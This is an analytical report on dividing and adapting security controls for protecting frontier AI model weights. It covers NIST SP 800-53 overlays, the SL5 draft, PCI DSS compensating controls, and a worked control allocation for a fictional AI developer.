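Thiergart and colleagues call this a partial overlay. They reproduce the catalogue's text unchanged, then add guidance and sometimes values for the blanks. They chose this format because organisations with high security needs already use SP 800-53 and can adopt an overlay more easily, and because it lets readers see exactly what SL5 adds. A complete version is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. A developer that met all 43 controls and nothing else would therefore be far from SL5.

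The draft also leaves many blanks for developers to fill. For example, its version of SC-7(10) doesn't specify how often to test the limit on outgoing data. Two companies could both claim to follow the standard while one tests weekly and the other every two years. A minimum frequency would be easy to add.

Some requirements have no equivalent in the catalogue. The draft takes its rules for secure rooms from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for areas where staff handle especially sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is stored in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

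Private companies may find it hard to reproduce the system behind these rules. The government normally accredits such rooms and grants security clearances. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the room, and the company would vet its own staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against states and suggest government help may be necessary. They also ask whether self-accreditation provides meaningful assurance, which is a strong concern because the company would want the room to open on time.

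### Threat, scope and ownership

Of the three efforts, only RAND's SL3 set and the SL5 standard focus on protecting a developer's weights from specific classes of attacker. COSIS has the widest scope but has not yet produced its part for developers.

| | COSIS | RAND's SL3 set | SL5 standard, first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Known attacks on AI systems, with no particular class of attacker | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
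| **Scope** | Users of AI first, developers later | Model weights | Weights, research, inputs and outputs |
| **Expected starting point** | The Moderate baseline and a working security programme | Not stated in the summary | Impact Level 6 in the complete version |
| **Size** | 11 worked examples and 48 proposals for predictive AI | 262 controls | 43 controls, limited to long lead times |
| **Time needed** | Series due in 2027, if resources allow | 6 to 12 months | Ready by 2028 or 2029 |
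| **Ownership** | Notes where company-wide services may already provide part of a control | No division in the summary | Names some roles, but not who provides each control |

The number of controls in a list is a poor guide to its strictness. The SL5 draft is the shortest complete list in the table, but one of its controls can require constructing a building.

COSIS does not label controls by ownership, but each worked example has an assumptions field that helps identify which controls may be common or hybrid. The field for AC-6 states that access to the AI system may be part of the company's general identity service, and the field for denial-of-service attacks lists protection by the IT department as an assumption. These notes are only suggestions, and a company with separate identity services for research and office work would have to decide which one applies.

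The SL5 standard assigns a few duties to particular people or companies. Chip makers must protect their products from tampering throughout design and manufacture, and at least one person with the highest sensitivity level must take part in approving operations on weights. The standard assigns most other duties to "the organization" without further detail. This vagueness could undermine some of the controls. For example, the two encryption devices on each link would lose much of their independence if the same administrators managed both through one sign-on service.

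SAFE-AI comes closest to the way NIST divides controls. Kressel and colleagues define organisational common controls as a baseline shared across IT systems and discuss hybrid controls as part of assessment. In an appendix on high-value assets, they list system-level and enterprise controls in separate tables. The SL3 and SL5 sets could add the same information in a column for each control's expected provider, and each developer could then change the entries to suit its organisation.

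Developers can work on both sets at once. While working towards SL3, a company can also negotiate with chip makers and plan its buildings for SL5, since those tasks take years and involve different staff. Waiting for NIST's overlay, which has no draft and may depend on funding, would be harder to justify.

### Adapting the catalogue or writing new controls

All of these efforts adapt SP 800-53, but some organisations have instead written controls specifically for AI. RAND's general list for AI systems uses its own identifiers. Its control MW.ACA-1 requires developers to encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorised staff, and MW.ACA-2 adds that access should depend on a person's role and privileges. The Cloud Security Alliance has a matrix of AI controls, with separate guidance for model providers.

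The main argument for adapting the catalogue is that most ways of stealing weights are not specific to AI. Only one of the nine categories of attack in RAND's 2024 report is. The others include stolen passwords, bribed employees and break-ins, which security staff have dealt with for decades. A new set of controls would have to cover all of this again, and might omit something that the older catalogue includes. The number of categories shows how much a purely AI-specific list would leave out, though not how often each kind of attack succeeds.

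Adapting the catalogue also means less work for everyone who has to use the result. NIST points out in its case for overlays that many organisations already apply the catalogue and have procedures for checking it. Kressel and colleagues expect that assessors can keep most of their existing process and change their plans only for the affected controls. A developer that sells to US agencies needs catalogue controls anyway, so with a separate AI set it would have to maintain two lists.

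New controls such as MW.ACA-1 can be clearer than existing ones while adding little to what is required. An engineer can see immediately that MW.ACA-1 is about weights, which the catalogue's controls on encryption and access don't mention, but those controls already require much the same thing. An overlay could provide the same clarity by stating that the existing controls apply to every copy of the weights.

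The case for new controls is stronger where the catalogue's wording seems to fit but the problem has changed. Control SI-3 in SP 800-53 requires organisations to protect systems against malicious code. The SL5 standard extends this to poisoned training data and to prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and applies the usual methods of updating detectors and raising alerts. Elsewhere, the standard describes reliable detection of such material as an unsolved research problem and the best defences as inadequate against sophisticated attackers. An assessor used to antivirus software might see a detector, an update schedule and an alert, and pass the control even if the detector misses most of the serious attacks.

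Writing a separate control for poisoned data would be more honest. The control could require the developer to measure how many planted samples its detector finds, record where each dataset came from, and limit the damage if poisoned data gets through. Some of these requirements could cite existing controls, such as the one on provenance. In its January outline, NIST invites suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

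A more fundamental objection is that an overlay starts from a list of safeguards, when the most secure systems may need a different design. RAND's plan for secure inference data centres, for example, works from the basic concept down to the circuits and includes only the functions the facility needs. Removing a web browser from a system protects it better than adding controls to the browser, but a team that starts from the catalogue may keep the browser because the catalogue has a control for it.

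This objection matters most at SL5. At SL3, developers need to protect general-purpose systems they already run, and few could replace them within a year. For a purpose-built SL5 facility, engineers can settle the design first and then use the catalogue to look for omissions. They would scope out controls for functions the facility lacks and record a reason for each.

Existing standards can also be used together. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to the phases of an AI system's life and aligns them with established security standards. It is not meant to replace compliance frameworks. SL5's rules for rooms likewise come from the intelligence agencies, since SP 800-53 had none.

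A developer can choose between adapting a catalogue control and writing a new one by asking whether an assessor could still pass the adapted control when the essential protection is missing. NIST's version of SC-7(10) could be passed that way because it specifies no method. Adapting it is enough, since the owner can specify the hardware limit and the dummy-file test. For poisoned data, a new control is justified because the SL5 standard's additions to SI-3 don't require the developer to show that its detector works. The new control should refer to SI-3 so that assessors can find it.

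## Compensating controls and exceptions

A compensating control replaces a required control and gives equivalent or comparable protection. A developer may need one when a baseline control won't work on a particular system, or would stop people from using the system properly, but the risk remains. NIST gives the example of systems that staff must operate in real time. A screen lock could interfere with their work, so the organisation may add physical security instead.

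### Substitutes, plans and accepted risks

Staff may call any departure from a rule an exception, but departures differ in how much protection they leave in place. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every operation that reads its model weights. A system without two-person approval could be in any of these positions:

| Position | Example | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
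| Compensating control | The weights are on machines from which no one person can copy them | Comparable to the original rule |
| Scoping | An evaluation environment queries an inference server and holds no weights | None needed, because the rule has nothing to apply to |
| Dated plan to fix a gap | The approval software for a new cluster will arrive in four months | None from the plan itself |
| Risk acceptance | A senior official lets one engineer work alone and records the decision | Only what the system already has |
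| Free choice of method | The rule says only that no one person may be able to copy the weights | Whatever the chosen method provides |

NIST has organisations finish scoping their controls before they consider compensating controls. They cannot scope a control out only because it is expensive, but NIST lets them use a compensating control if the original is not cost-effective.

A dated plan, which NIST calls a plan of action and milestones, describes a future repair. The developer can combine it with a temporary compensating control, such as keeping weights off the new cluster until the approval software arrives. After the repair, assessors retest the repaired control. NIST has them add the new findings to their report without changing the original ones, so the record still shows that the gap existed. Regulators can also impose such plans. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*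 (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) outlines three possible compliance regimes for AI developers, all of which include corrective action plans as an enforcement tool.

When an official accepts a risk, the deficiency stays in the assessment report, and the organisation watches for changes in the threat, the vulnerability, and the likelihood and impact of harm. A compensating control usually involves some risk acceptance too, because few substitutes match the original control exactly. The official then accepts only the risk that the substitute leaves uncovered.

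When a rule prescribes a result, developers can choose how to achieve it. They need to justify a substitute only when a rule prescribes the method. Mitch and colleagues' government-enforced regime would include both kinds of rule, so developers would have to check which kind each requirement was.

### NIST's conditions for a substitute

In its baseline document, NIST sets four conditions for using compensating controls. The organisation must:

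- select them from the SP 800-53 catalogue where it contains suitable ones
- explain how they satisfy the requirement and why it could not implement the baseline control
- take controls from other sources only if the catalogue has nothing appropriate
- assess and accept the risk of using them.

The preference for catalogue controls helps assessors, who already know how to test them. An organisation may need several controls to replace one. NIST adds that substitutes are not a way to avoid requirements.

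These conditions still leave organisations a lot of discretion. An organisation can cite technical obstacles or cost, or argue that the original control would harm its mission or business. Almost any security measure slows research, so a developer could make that last argument often. NIST also gives no procedure for deciding whether a compensating control provides comparable protection.

In one of NIST's examples, a small organisation with too few staff to separate duties may instead audit more often, train people for their roles or screen them more strictly. More frequent audits may be adequate where the organisation can reverse the damage, for instance by restoring an altered record. But an audit that discovers a theft of model weights comes too late, because the developer cannot recall the copy. A developer could therefore follow NIST's example and still end up with a poor substitute for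 separating duties.

### The payment-card test

PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the security rules for businesses that handle card data, has a stricter test. PCI SSC is the industry council that maintains the standard, while card brands and merchants' banks decide who has to comply.

To use a compensating control, a business must have a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. A typical case is an old system that the business cannot update, according to PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0*, an interview with the council's director of data security standards. PCI SSC's slide presentation *All About INFI* rules out poor planning and convenience for the sake of pleasing customers as valid reasons.

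The substitute must then meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement. To find the intent, a business can consult the objective that PCI SSC publishes for most requirements, or the short statement of purpose it refers businesses to for the rest. The substitute must also provide a similar level of defence, so that it offsets the risk the original was meant to reduce. A measure with the right aim can still fail this test if it is much easier to defeat than the original.

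A compensating control must also go "above and beyond" the other requirements, which prevents a business from counting the same measure twice. In PCI SSC's example, a business must encrypt administrators' passwords when sending them over the network. A business that cannot do so may not substitute complex passwords and account lockouts, because the standard already requires both and neither stops an eavesdropper from reading an unencrypted password.

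A measure that the standard requires elsewhere, but not for the item under review, may count as a compensating control. A business can also combine required measures with new ones. For example, if a supplier has not yet released a patch for a flaw that attackers can reach over the network, the business might isolate that part of the network, allow only necessary devices to connect, and monitor all traffic to the flawed interface.

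The business has to deal with any additional risk from departing from the requirement, and the compensating control must work both now and in the future. It can't make up for a missed task. If staff missed an access rights review two quarters ago, no later measure makes that quarter compliant.

The business then completes a worksheet that covers the constraint, the substitute, the objectives of both controls, the additional risk, and how the business tested the substitute and will maintain it. An assessor reviews every substitute each year. This is useful even when the substitute hasn't changed, because a new network connection elsewhere may have made it less effective, or the constraint may have disappeared.

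### The customized approach

A business that could meet a requirement as written but prefers another method can use a separate option called the customized approach. It must achieve the requirement's published objective with controls of its own design. It does not need a constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement as written, but it has to provide more evidence.

For each customized control, the business analyses the risk, tests whether the control works and keeps monitoring it. The assessor has to devise new tests because the standard's own cannot be used. PCI SSC expects the result to be at least as secure as the original method. It intends the option for organisations with strong risk management, such as those with a dedicated risk department. Businesses that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use this option, and some requirements are not eligible for it.

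A business may not use a compensating control to make up for a customized control that falls short, because a business that designs its own control is expected to make it work. It can use both options for the same requirement on different systems. In its interview, PCI SSC describes a business that uses a compensating control for malware protection on one type of server, where a constraint applies, and a customized control on other systems.

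The two options are easy to confuse, and PCI SSC published further guidance on them in June 2026. The council stressed that the documents must make sense without unwritten background knowledge, and that an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026) calls compensating controls reactive because they respond to an obstacle, while the council's slides call them proactive. Both descriptions can be right if the business knows about the obstacle and puts the compensating control in place before the assessor arrives.

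An AI developer could copy this division. A team whose hardware cannot encrypt weights during processing would apply for a compensating control. A team that believes it has a better design would have to prove that it meets the objective, and could not cite hardship as an excuse if it failed.

### Whether to allow substitutes at all

Rules for electricity, nuclear plants, health care and defence suppliers allow departures of various kinds, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows alternative measures. The argument for doing so depends on three premises:

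1. Requirements exist to achieve objectives.
2. Systems differ, so a method that suits most of them will not suit all.
3. A competent person can judge whether another method achieves the objective equally well.

If all three are true, refusing a good substitute makes work harder without making anything safer.

Often nobody has written down the objective a requirement serves. Two-person approval, for example, might be meant to stop a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen password, an honest engineer about to make a mistake, or all three. If the team that wants an exception gets to define the objective, it will probably choose one that its substitute control meets.

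The remedy is to write down each requirement's objective when adopting it, before anyone asks for an exception. PCI SSC has done this for most of its requirements, so it is feasible even for a long standard. AI developers will have to do much of this work themselves, because NIST's overlay for them is still only a proposed use case. If a requirement has several objectives, a compensating control should have to meet all of them.

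**Systems differ, but any company can claim that its own are special.** NIST bases its baselines on assumptions about typical systems, such as that they are networked and general-purpose, and accepts that some controls may not apply where those assumptions are false. Many AI systems don't fit these assumptions. But a developer racing to release a model could also describe every delay as a business constraint, and its managers would have little reason to disagree.

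PCI SSC doesn't accept convenience or poor planning as a justification, which answers part of this objection. A developer can also ask what would remove the constraint. If new hardware would solve the problem in six months, approval for the substitute should expire then. The developer should also count the requests. When ten teams claim the same constraint, someone senior needs to find out whether the requirement is badly designed or the company is treating inconvenience as impossibility.

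**The hardest part is judging whether a compensating control protects as well as the one it replaces, especially when the attacker is a state.** Nobody can run the same espionage operation against two designs and compare the results. The scores from RAND's experts were estimates, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. NIST's baselines offer little help because they don't address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who remain in a network for a long time). A substitute could therefore match a baseline control and still be inadequate against an intelligence agency. The Foundation for American Innovation says that frontier developers currently have to treat their infrastructure like a traditional data centre or improvise control sets without a consistent, proven basis for assurance.

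Defenders of substitutes can reply that nobody has measured how well the original control works against a state attacker either. The developer has to compare the two controls, which is easier than measuring how well either one works. It can list each route the original control blocks, then check whether the substitute also blocks it and how many people or independent layers an attacker would have to defeat. NIST recommends considering groups of controls that work together, since one control rarely meets a requirement alone.

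This reply is convincing when the two methods work in similar ways. For example, replacing one approver with an equally independent one changes little. The reply is much weaker when a developer wants to replace prevention with detection, or a physical barrier with software, because the comparison depends on how skilled the attacker is. Developers can reasonably allow well-documented substitutes at SL3, but at SL5 they should approve a substitute only if it removes the route of attack or closely resembles the original control.

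### Interactive research under a two-person rule

Requiring two-person approval for every read of a model's weights would stop research on the model's internal workings. Researchers doing this work read some of the weights, look at the result and decide what to read next. If a researcher does this 200 times a day and each approval takes five minutes, the approvals alone take nearly 17 hours.

In NIST's catalogue, two-person approval is enhancement AC-3(2), dual authorisation. None of the baselines include it, so a developer that has this rule has added it, perhaps because RAND's SL3 measures include approval by several people. When the developer adds the rule, it should also record the objective, which here is to prevent any one person, or anyone using one person's account, from copying the weights or altering the original.

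The constraint seems legitimate, but the team still has to document it. A smaller model with less sensitive weights might be enough for most experiments, in which case the team needs the exception only for the rest. The team should also try approving batches of reads in advance, though that won't work if each step depends on the one before.

One proposal moves the researchers' machines inside the weight store's boundary, behind the earlier example's hardware limit of 127 kilobits per second. The researchers can run any number of approved operations without asking anyone. The software returns measurements and small samples of weights, up to 100 megabytes per researcher per day, and cannot change the stored originals. Two people must still approve larger exports, new operations and changes to the limits.

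At 100 megabytes a day, one researcher would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, to copy out a 1-terabyte model. Compression would shorten this, but the margin is wide. If someone defeated the software quota, the hardware limit would still make the theft take about two years.

The other proposal leaves the researchers on the ordinary research cluster with full access. The software records every read, and a security analyst checks the records the next morning. If the cluster has a 10-gigabit connection to the outside, a thief could send out the whole terabyte in just over 13 minutes.

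| Test | Restricted machines inside the store | Full access with next-day review |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate constraint** | Yes, if the trials confirm it | Yes, on the same evidence |
| **Intent of the original** | One person still cannot take or alter the weights | One person can do both |
| **Similar defence** | A large theft needs a second person or many years | A theft can finish hours before the review |
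| **Beyond existing requirements** | The quota, the fixed operations and joint control of changes are new | An access log is already required at SL1, so only the review is new |
| **Additional risk** | Slow leaks and misuse of the model, so the team adds alerts and reviews unusual requests | The plan does nothing to stop a copy from leaving |
| **Present and future** | Monthly attempts to exceed the limits, and a new review after each software change | The review continues, but each one looks at the day before |
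| **Result** | Passes | Fails |

The hardware limit could not pass the test by itself, because the developer already requires it for everything inside the weight store and would be counting it twice. PCI SSC's rule on combinations allows the developer to combine it with the new measures.

The result also depends on the written objective. If the developer had wanted two-person approval to prevent anyone from using the model alone, the restricted machines would not be an adequate substitute, because a researcher could still query the model without a colleague. The proposal also would not satisfy the SL5 standard's requirements for the Weight Enclave, which does not allow this kind of interactive work.

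The second proposal would be better if the analyst watched the records live and could cut the connection. She would then have 13 minutes to notice the theft, understand it and act. That is better than waiting until morning, but still a weak substitute, because the original rule stops the thief before any data leaves.

### Approving a substitute for a common control

For a system-specific control, the system's owner proposes the compensating control and the system's authorising official decides whether to approve it. Under NIST's risk management process, a designated representative may approve the security plan on the official's behalf, but only the official can accept risk. NIST's conditions for using a compensating control include accepting its risk, so neither the representative nor a research lead who wants faster access can approve one.

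A substitute for a common control affects systems whose owners may never have asked for it. Suppose the company's identity service requires a hardware key at every sign-on, and a shortage leaves new employees without keys for three months. The platform team, which provides the service, proposes letting those employees sign on with one-time codes from a phone app, but only from company laptops.

The official who authorises common controls decides whether the team may offer the altered service. They should consult the senior person responsible for organisation-wide risk, because several systems may depend on the result. NIST requires that both the provider and the owners of the inheriting systems receive the decision. The decision must also state any restrictions and the level of system impact that the control can support. For example, the official might allow the codes for office systems but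 forbid them for any system that holds model weights.

Each system's official still has to decide whether to accept the altered service. An employee can be tricked into typing a one-time code into a fake website, a risk that may be tolerable for the company calendar but not for the weight store. If the store's official rejects the codes, the store's owner can deny access to accounts without hardware keys and leave the identity service unchanged for everyone else.

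The platform team should give notice before it switches to codes, or the weight store will run for a time on a control that its official has not accepted. In an emergency, the team could disconnect the most sensitive systems from the service until their officials decide whether to accept the codes.

When an outside company provides a common control, it may propose a substitute, but the developer still has to accept the risk. The contract should therefore require the company to disclose any substitute in advance. Otherwise, the operator of a rented data centre could replace its night guards with cameras and disclose the change only in the next annual report.

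Sometimes a single system needs an exception from a common control that works well for the others. For example, a research cluster with unusual hardware might be unable to use the central logging service. The official responsible for the cluster can approve a local substitute, but the logging team has to know about it, because its analysts would otherwise assume the missing logs meant that nothing was happening there.

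The senior security officer should keep one register of all approved substitutes, with their expiry dates and the other controls they depend on. Five system owners might each replace a different requirement with closer monitoring, and each substitute might be acceptable on its own. But if all five rely on the same three analysts, a busy night could weaken all five at once, and none of the five officials would see that risk from a single system's file.

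## A worked allocation for one AI developer

The following example divides twelve security requirements among the staff of a fictional AI developer. The developer owns one data hall, which houses a training cluster, an inference service with a public API, and an evaluation environment. Each system holds a full copy of the same model, whose weights take up 1 terabyte. The evaluation team needs its own copy because some of its tests modify the model. The developer wants to stop criminal groups and insiders, the attackers that SL3 addresses.

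Each system has an owner who manages the team that runs it. Several central teams serve all three systems. The platform team runs staff accounts, a small cryptography team looks after encryption keys, and security operations collects logs and investigates break-ins.

### Twelve requirements and their owners

| Kind | Requirement | Owner | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint a senior owner for weight security | Chief executive | Signed appointment and a record of refused exceptions | Only the company's head can give one person authority over every team |
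| Governance | Keep a register of weight copies | Chief security officer | A storage scan finds no unlisted copy | Copies move between systems, so no system's owner sees them all |
| Governance | Run an insider-risk programme | Head of insider risk | Notes of case reviews with the personnel and legal departments | Warning signs appear in different departments |
| Common | Require hardware keys at sign-on | Platform team | Sign-on without a key fails on all three systems | Staff use one identity everywhere |
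| Common | Manage encryption keys | Cryptography team | Every key release matches an approved machine | Specialists can guard the keys, and the platform team cannot release them |
| Common | Collect logs centrally | Security operations | A test event from each system is still there a year later | Investigators must follow an intruder from one system to another |
| Common | Secure the data hall | Facilities manager | Entry records, inspections and proof that staff destroyed old disks | All three systems share the building |
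| System-specific | Give users a narrow interface to the weights | Each system's owner | A list of permitted commands, and a failed attempt to read the weights file | Engineers, customers and testers need different commands |
| System-specific | Limit outbound data | Each system's owner | A dummy file takes as long to leave as the limit predicts | A limit that suits training would cut off customers |
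| System-specific | Encrypt weights in use | Each system's owner | The key service refuses a server with outdated software | The method depends on the system's chips and software |
| Hybrid | Respond to incidents | Security operations for the company plan, each system's owner for the shutdown procedure | A joint exercise on each system | Investigators can work anywhere, but only the owner knows how to stop the system safely |
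| Hybrid | Patch software | Security operations for deadlines and scans, each system's owner for testing and installation | A scan after each deadline | One team can track new flaws, but each system has its own maintenance times |

The chief security officer is the senior owner of weight security, but the chief executive is responsible for making sure that someone always holds that role.

The register has to cover more than the models in use. RAND's controls for model weights include a central inventory, but only of production models, which would leave out checkpoints and the copies that testers have modified. They also call for regular backups of the weights, which are more copies to guard. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires a registry of all devices and locations that store the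 parameters of unreleased models. The fictional developer's register lists these devices and locations for all its models.

The twelve requirements cover only weights. The developer would need a separate set for its algorithmic insights, which RAND considers far harder to contain.

The insider-risk programme also has to cover AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count among the possible insiders in a data centre because they act autonomously. The developer therefore gives each agent its own account and makes a named employee responsible for what it does.

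RAND's baseline controls call for 90 days of camera recordings and entry logs for the data hall. The developer keeps its access logs for a year. If it kept the entry logs for only 90 days and discovered a theft after six months, investigators would know which account had copied the weights but could not check who had been in the hall. The developer therefore keeps the hall's entry logs for a year too.

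An organisation can apply one control several times with different values, which NIST calls iteration. The developer does this with the limit on outbound data. The training cluster and the evaluation environment may each send 127 kilobits per second, as in the earlier example, while the inference service may send 300 gigabytes a day. A thief could take the model within days at that rate, so the service's owner also checks a sample of the answers for hidden data.

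RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists 15 families of controls across four phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. It repeats 11 of them in every phase because staff must apply the same safeguard differently in each. These 11 include access control and logging, so each system's owner still has some work to do even when a shared service provides them.

### Counting the implementations

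An implementation here is one thing that somebody has to build and an assessor has to check. Let *n* be the number of systems, and let *G*, *C*, *S* and *H* be the numbers of governance, common, system-specific and hybrid controls.

- The developer builds each governance control once, which makes *G* implementations.
- It builds each common control once, which makes *C*.
- It builds each system-specific control once per system, which makes *nS*.
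- Each hybrid control has one central part and one part per system, which makes (*n* + 1)*H*.

The total is therefore:

**N = G + C + nS + (n + 1)H**

With three systems, N = 3 + 4 + (3 × 3) + (4 × 2) = 24. If each system's owner built all twelve controls separately, the total would be 12 × 3 = 36.

| Number of systems | With shared controls | Every system does everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 |
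| 2 | 19 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 29 | 48 |

Each new system adds five implementations if the developer shares controls, and twelve if it doesn't. A developer with only one system has slightly more to build if it divides the controls, because each hybrid control then has two parts. It may still want to divide them if it expects to add a second system soon.

Comparing against 36 implementations overstates the saving, since no company would appoint three senior owners for weight security. If the developer sets up its three governance controls once in either case, the count without sharing is 3 + (9 × 3) = 30 implementations, and sharing saves six instead of twelve.

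The total also depends on how the developer classifies its controls. Central logging is a common control here because one fixed list of events applies to all three systems. If each owner chose the events to record, logging would be hybrid and the total would rise to 27. If the evaluation team stopped running tests that need the weights, its environment would no longer need a weight interface or encryption in use, and the total would fall to 22. The environment would still need its outbound limit to contain the model's actions.

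### Effort and coordination

The formula counts every implementation equally, although guarding a data hall day and night takes far more work than signing the appointment of a senior owner. A shared service may also cost more than any one of the services it replaces, because it has to satisfy its most demanding user. To estimate its costs, a developer should estimate the working days needed for each of the 24 implementations.

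The formula also omits coordination. Each system relies on four common controls and on the central part of two hybrid ones, so three systems create 18 dependencies and four create 24. There would be none if each system implemented all its own controls. For each dependency, the system's team and the control's provider have to agree on what the provider supplies and how it reports changes. NIST says deciding whether a control should be common, hybrid or system-specific is usually straightforward, but carrying out that decision takes significant planning and coordination.

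NIST also warns that system-specific controls may not work properly with common ones. The evaluation team might, for example, write its logs in a format that the central service cannot read. Both controls would count as finished, but security operations would receive no logs it could use.

Nor does a lower total mean better protection, since one failure of the shared key service could expose all three copies of the weights.

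### Training chips that cannot encrypt weights in use

Now suppose the developer discovers that its training chips have no protected memory. The inference and evaluation systems use newer chips and can still meet the requirement. The training cluster's owner applies for a compensating control, which must meet the original objective and go beyond measures the developer already requires.

| Entry | Compensating-control record for the training cluster |
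|---|---|
| **Requirement** | Encrypt weights in use |
| **Objective** | Nobody can read decrypted weights from a server, whether as an administrator, through another program or by physical access |
| **Constraint** | The chips lack protected memory, and the supplier cannot deliver replacements for 14 months |
| **Substitute** | 1. Servers run only signed training jobs and block all logins while they hold weights.<br>2. Staff clear a server's memory and restart it before any maintenance.<br>3. A locked cage around the cluster opens only for two authorised people together. |
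| **Beyond existing rules** | Existing rules limit engineers' commands and entry to the hall, but they allow administrators to log in and technicians to work alone |
| **Remaining risk** | An intruder who takes over the operating system, or hides code in a signed job, could read the weights |
| **Monthly tests** | An administrator tries to log in to a running server, a technician tries to enter the cage alone, and testers search a restarted server for leftover weights |
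| **Owners** | Training cluster's owner for the servers, facilities manager for the cage |
| **Approval** | The cluster's authorising official accepts the remaining risk, and the official for common controls approves the change to the hall |
| **Review and expiry** | Review after 12 months; expires after 14 months, or earlier if the new chips arrive or anyone else starts to use the cluster |

The outbound limit would slow a thief who had read the weights, but it is not part of the substitute because the developer already requires it.

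The login ban must also cover the servers' remote management controllers, which let administrators bypass the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation advises developers to start from NIST's High baseline and document where management networks and the links between AI chips need compensating controls. The chip links also carry decrypted weights, so the cage must enclose their cables and switches as well as the servers.

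The substitute gives reasonable protection against a dishonest technician or administrator. It is weaker than encryption against an intruder who takes over the operating system, because it only makes the takeover harder. The official could accept that risk at SL3 if the cluster has few outside connections. If staff could reach it from the office network, one infected laptop might give an intruder a way in, and the official should refuse. The substitute would also be inadequate against an intelligence agency, which might be able to exploit an unknown flaw in the operating system.

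The cage will also slow repairs. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If every repair needed an immediate visit by two people, technicians would be tempted to prop the door open. The draft describes training methods in which the remaining servers redo the lost work and the run continues. With these methods, staff could leave a failed server until a scheduled daily visit.

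The record replaces one implementation with three, so the total rises from 24 to 26. The developer should also keep its order for the new chips. SecurityWeek reported that RAND wants confidential computing to be standard for model weights. A substitute could easily become permanent if its expiry date is not enforced.

### Moving the inference service to an outside cloud

For the second change, suppose the original table still applies and the developer moves its inference service to a cloud company's servers, while training and evaluation stay in its own hall. According to NIST's glossary entry for *control inheritance*, a system can inherit all or part of a control. Here the cloud company takes over some or all of the work for six of the twelve requirements.

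| Requirement | Owner for the inference service before | Owner after the move | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the data hall | Facilities manager | Cloud company | An audit report for the right building, and contract terms on destroying old disks |
| Collect logs centrally | Security operations | Security operations for the service's logs, cloud company for logs of its own machines and administrators | A test event that the cloud company records and passes on |
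| Limit outbound data | Inference team | Inference team sets the limit, cloud company's network enforces it | A timed transfer of the dummy file from the new servers |
| Encrypt weights in use | Inference team | Inference team approves the software, cloud company supplies suitable chips | Proof from the new servers' hardware of which software they run |
| Respond to incidents | Security operations and inference team | The same two, plus the cloud company | A joint exercise and emergency contacts at both companies |
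| Patch software | Security operations and inference team | The same two for the service's software, cloud company for firmware and host software | A list of current firmware versions |

The other six requirements have the same owners as before, although some of the work changes. The chief security officer adds the new locations to the register and checks that staff have deleted the copies on the old servers. The platform team makes sure that staff need hardware keys to sign in to the cloud company's control panel. The head of insider risk cannot investigate the cloud company's technicians, so the contract has to specify who vets them.

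The developer should run the key service itself, so that no employee of the cloud company can release a decryption key. Encryption in use also becomes more important, because outsiders now run the servers. A locked cage would not be a substitute, because the cloud company could unlock it.

Moving the service increases the number of implementations to check from 24 to 30. The developer still has some part in all 24 original ones, though several are now smaller, and it also needs evidence about the six that the cloud company provides.

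If nobody updates the table, the most serious gap is in physical security. The table still lists the facilities manager as the owner of data-hall security for all three systems. She still guards the old hall and her entry records are in order, so an assessor passes the requirement. But nobody has asked who can enter the cloud company's hall or what happens to a disk that fails there. Encryption limits the damage if someone steals a disk. A technician with access to a running server is more dangerous, because physical attacks are a weak point of confidential computing.

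A developer that relies on published checklists might miss this gap. Four of RAND's eight baseline controls for computers on a developer's own premises concern physical access or hardware disposal, but none of its six for cloud computing do. A developer that switched from the on-premises list to the cloud list could conclude that it no longer had to consider physical security. RAND's separate list for model weights includes guards, badges and surveillance, so the developer has to use that list alongside the cloud one.

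A vague entry in the table would be almost as bad as an outdated one. Continuum GRC, which sells compliance software, says that when one cloud service relies on another's controls, its security plan must describe them simply as "inherited". Reviewers then decide whether the controls are appropriate. The developer's table needs more detail, including the provider's name, the building and the date of the latest evidence.

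The developer can make such a gap hard to overlook by linking the table to the key service. The service would release a decryption key to a new location only after the location appears in the register and the chief security officer has confirmed who owns each of the twelve requirements there. If somebody forgot to update the table, the new servers could not decrypt the weights, and the inference team would notice the problem before any customer did.

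## How other sectors divide and adapt security requirements

Power companies, hospitals, nuclear plants and defence suppliers also must decide which security requirements apply to the whole company, which protections several sites can share, and when a substitute protection is acceptable. Outside bodies make some of these decisions for them. US rules for these industries range from detailed instructions to broad objectives, and the broad objectives give companies more freedom to divide the work themselves.

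### RAND's comparison of US regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared several of these regimes for RAND in 2025 to find lessons for AI security. They looked at who sets the requirements, what those requirements are, how compliance is checked, and what happens to companies that fall short. They chose regimes that differ in who leads them, whether they protect data or physical sites, and whether participation is voluntary.

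The study also included literature reviews and 17 interviews, conducted from January to March 2025, with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The interviews focused on which controls AI developers find hardest and where the government could help, so the findings about other industries depend more on published documents.

The text refers to seven regimes, but a table of the selected cases lists eight. The extra one is probably FedRAMP, which is in that table but not in a later one that compares the regimes.

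Some federal officials were reluctant to give interviews during the change of administration, and few current employees of AI companies took part. A bigger limitation is that little public data exists on how well companies under each regime protect themselves, so Mitch and colleagues could not conclude which approach gives the best security. They also warn that some features of the regimes may be political compromises. An AI developer or a legislator can use the comparison to see how each regime works and what has gone wrong, but not to find a proven model to copy.

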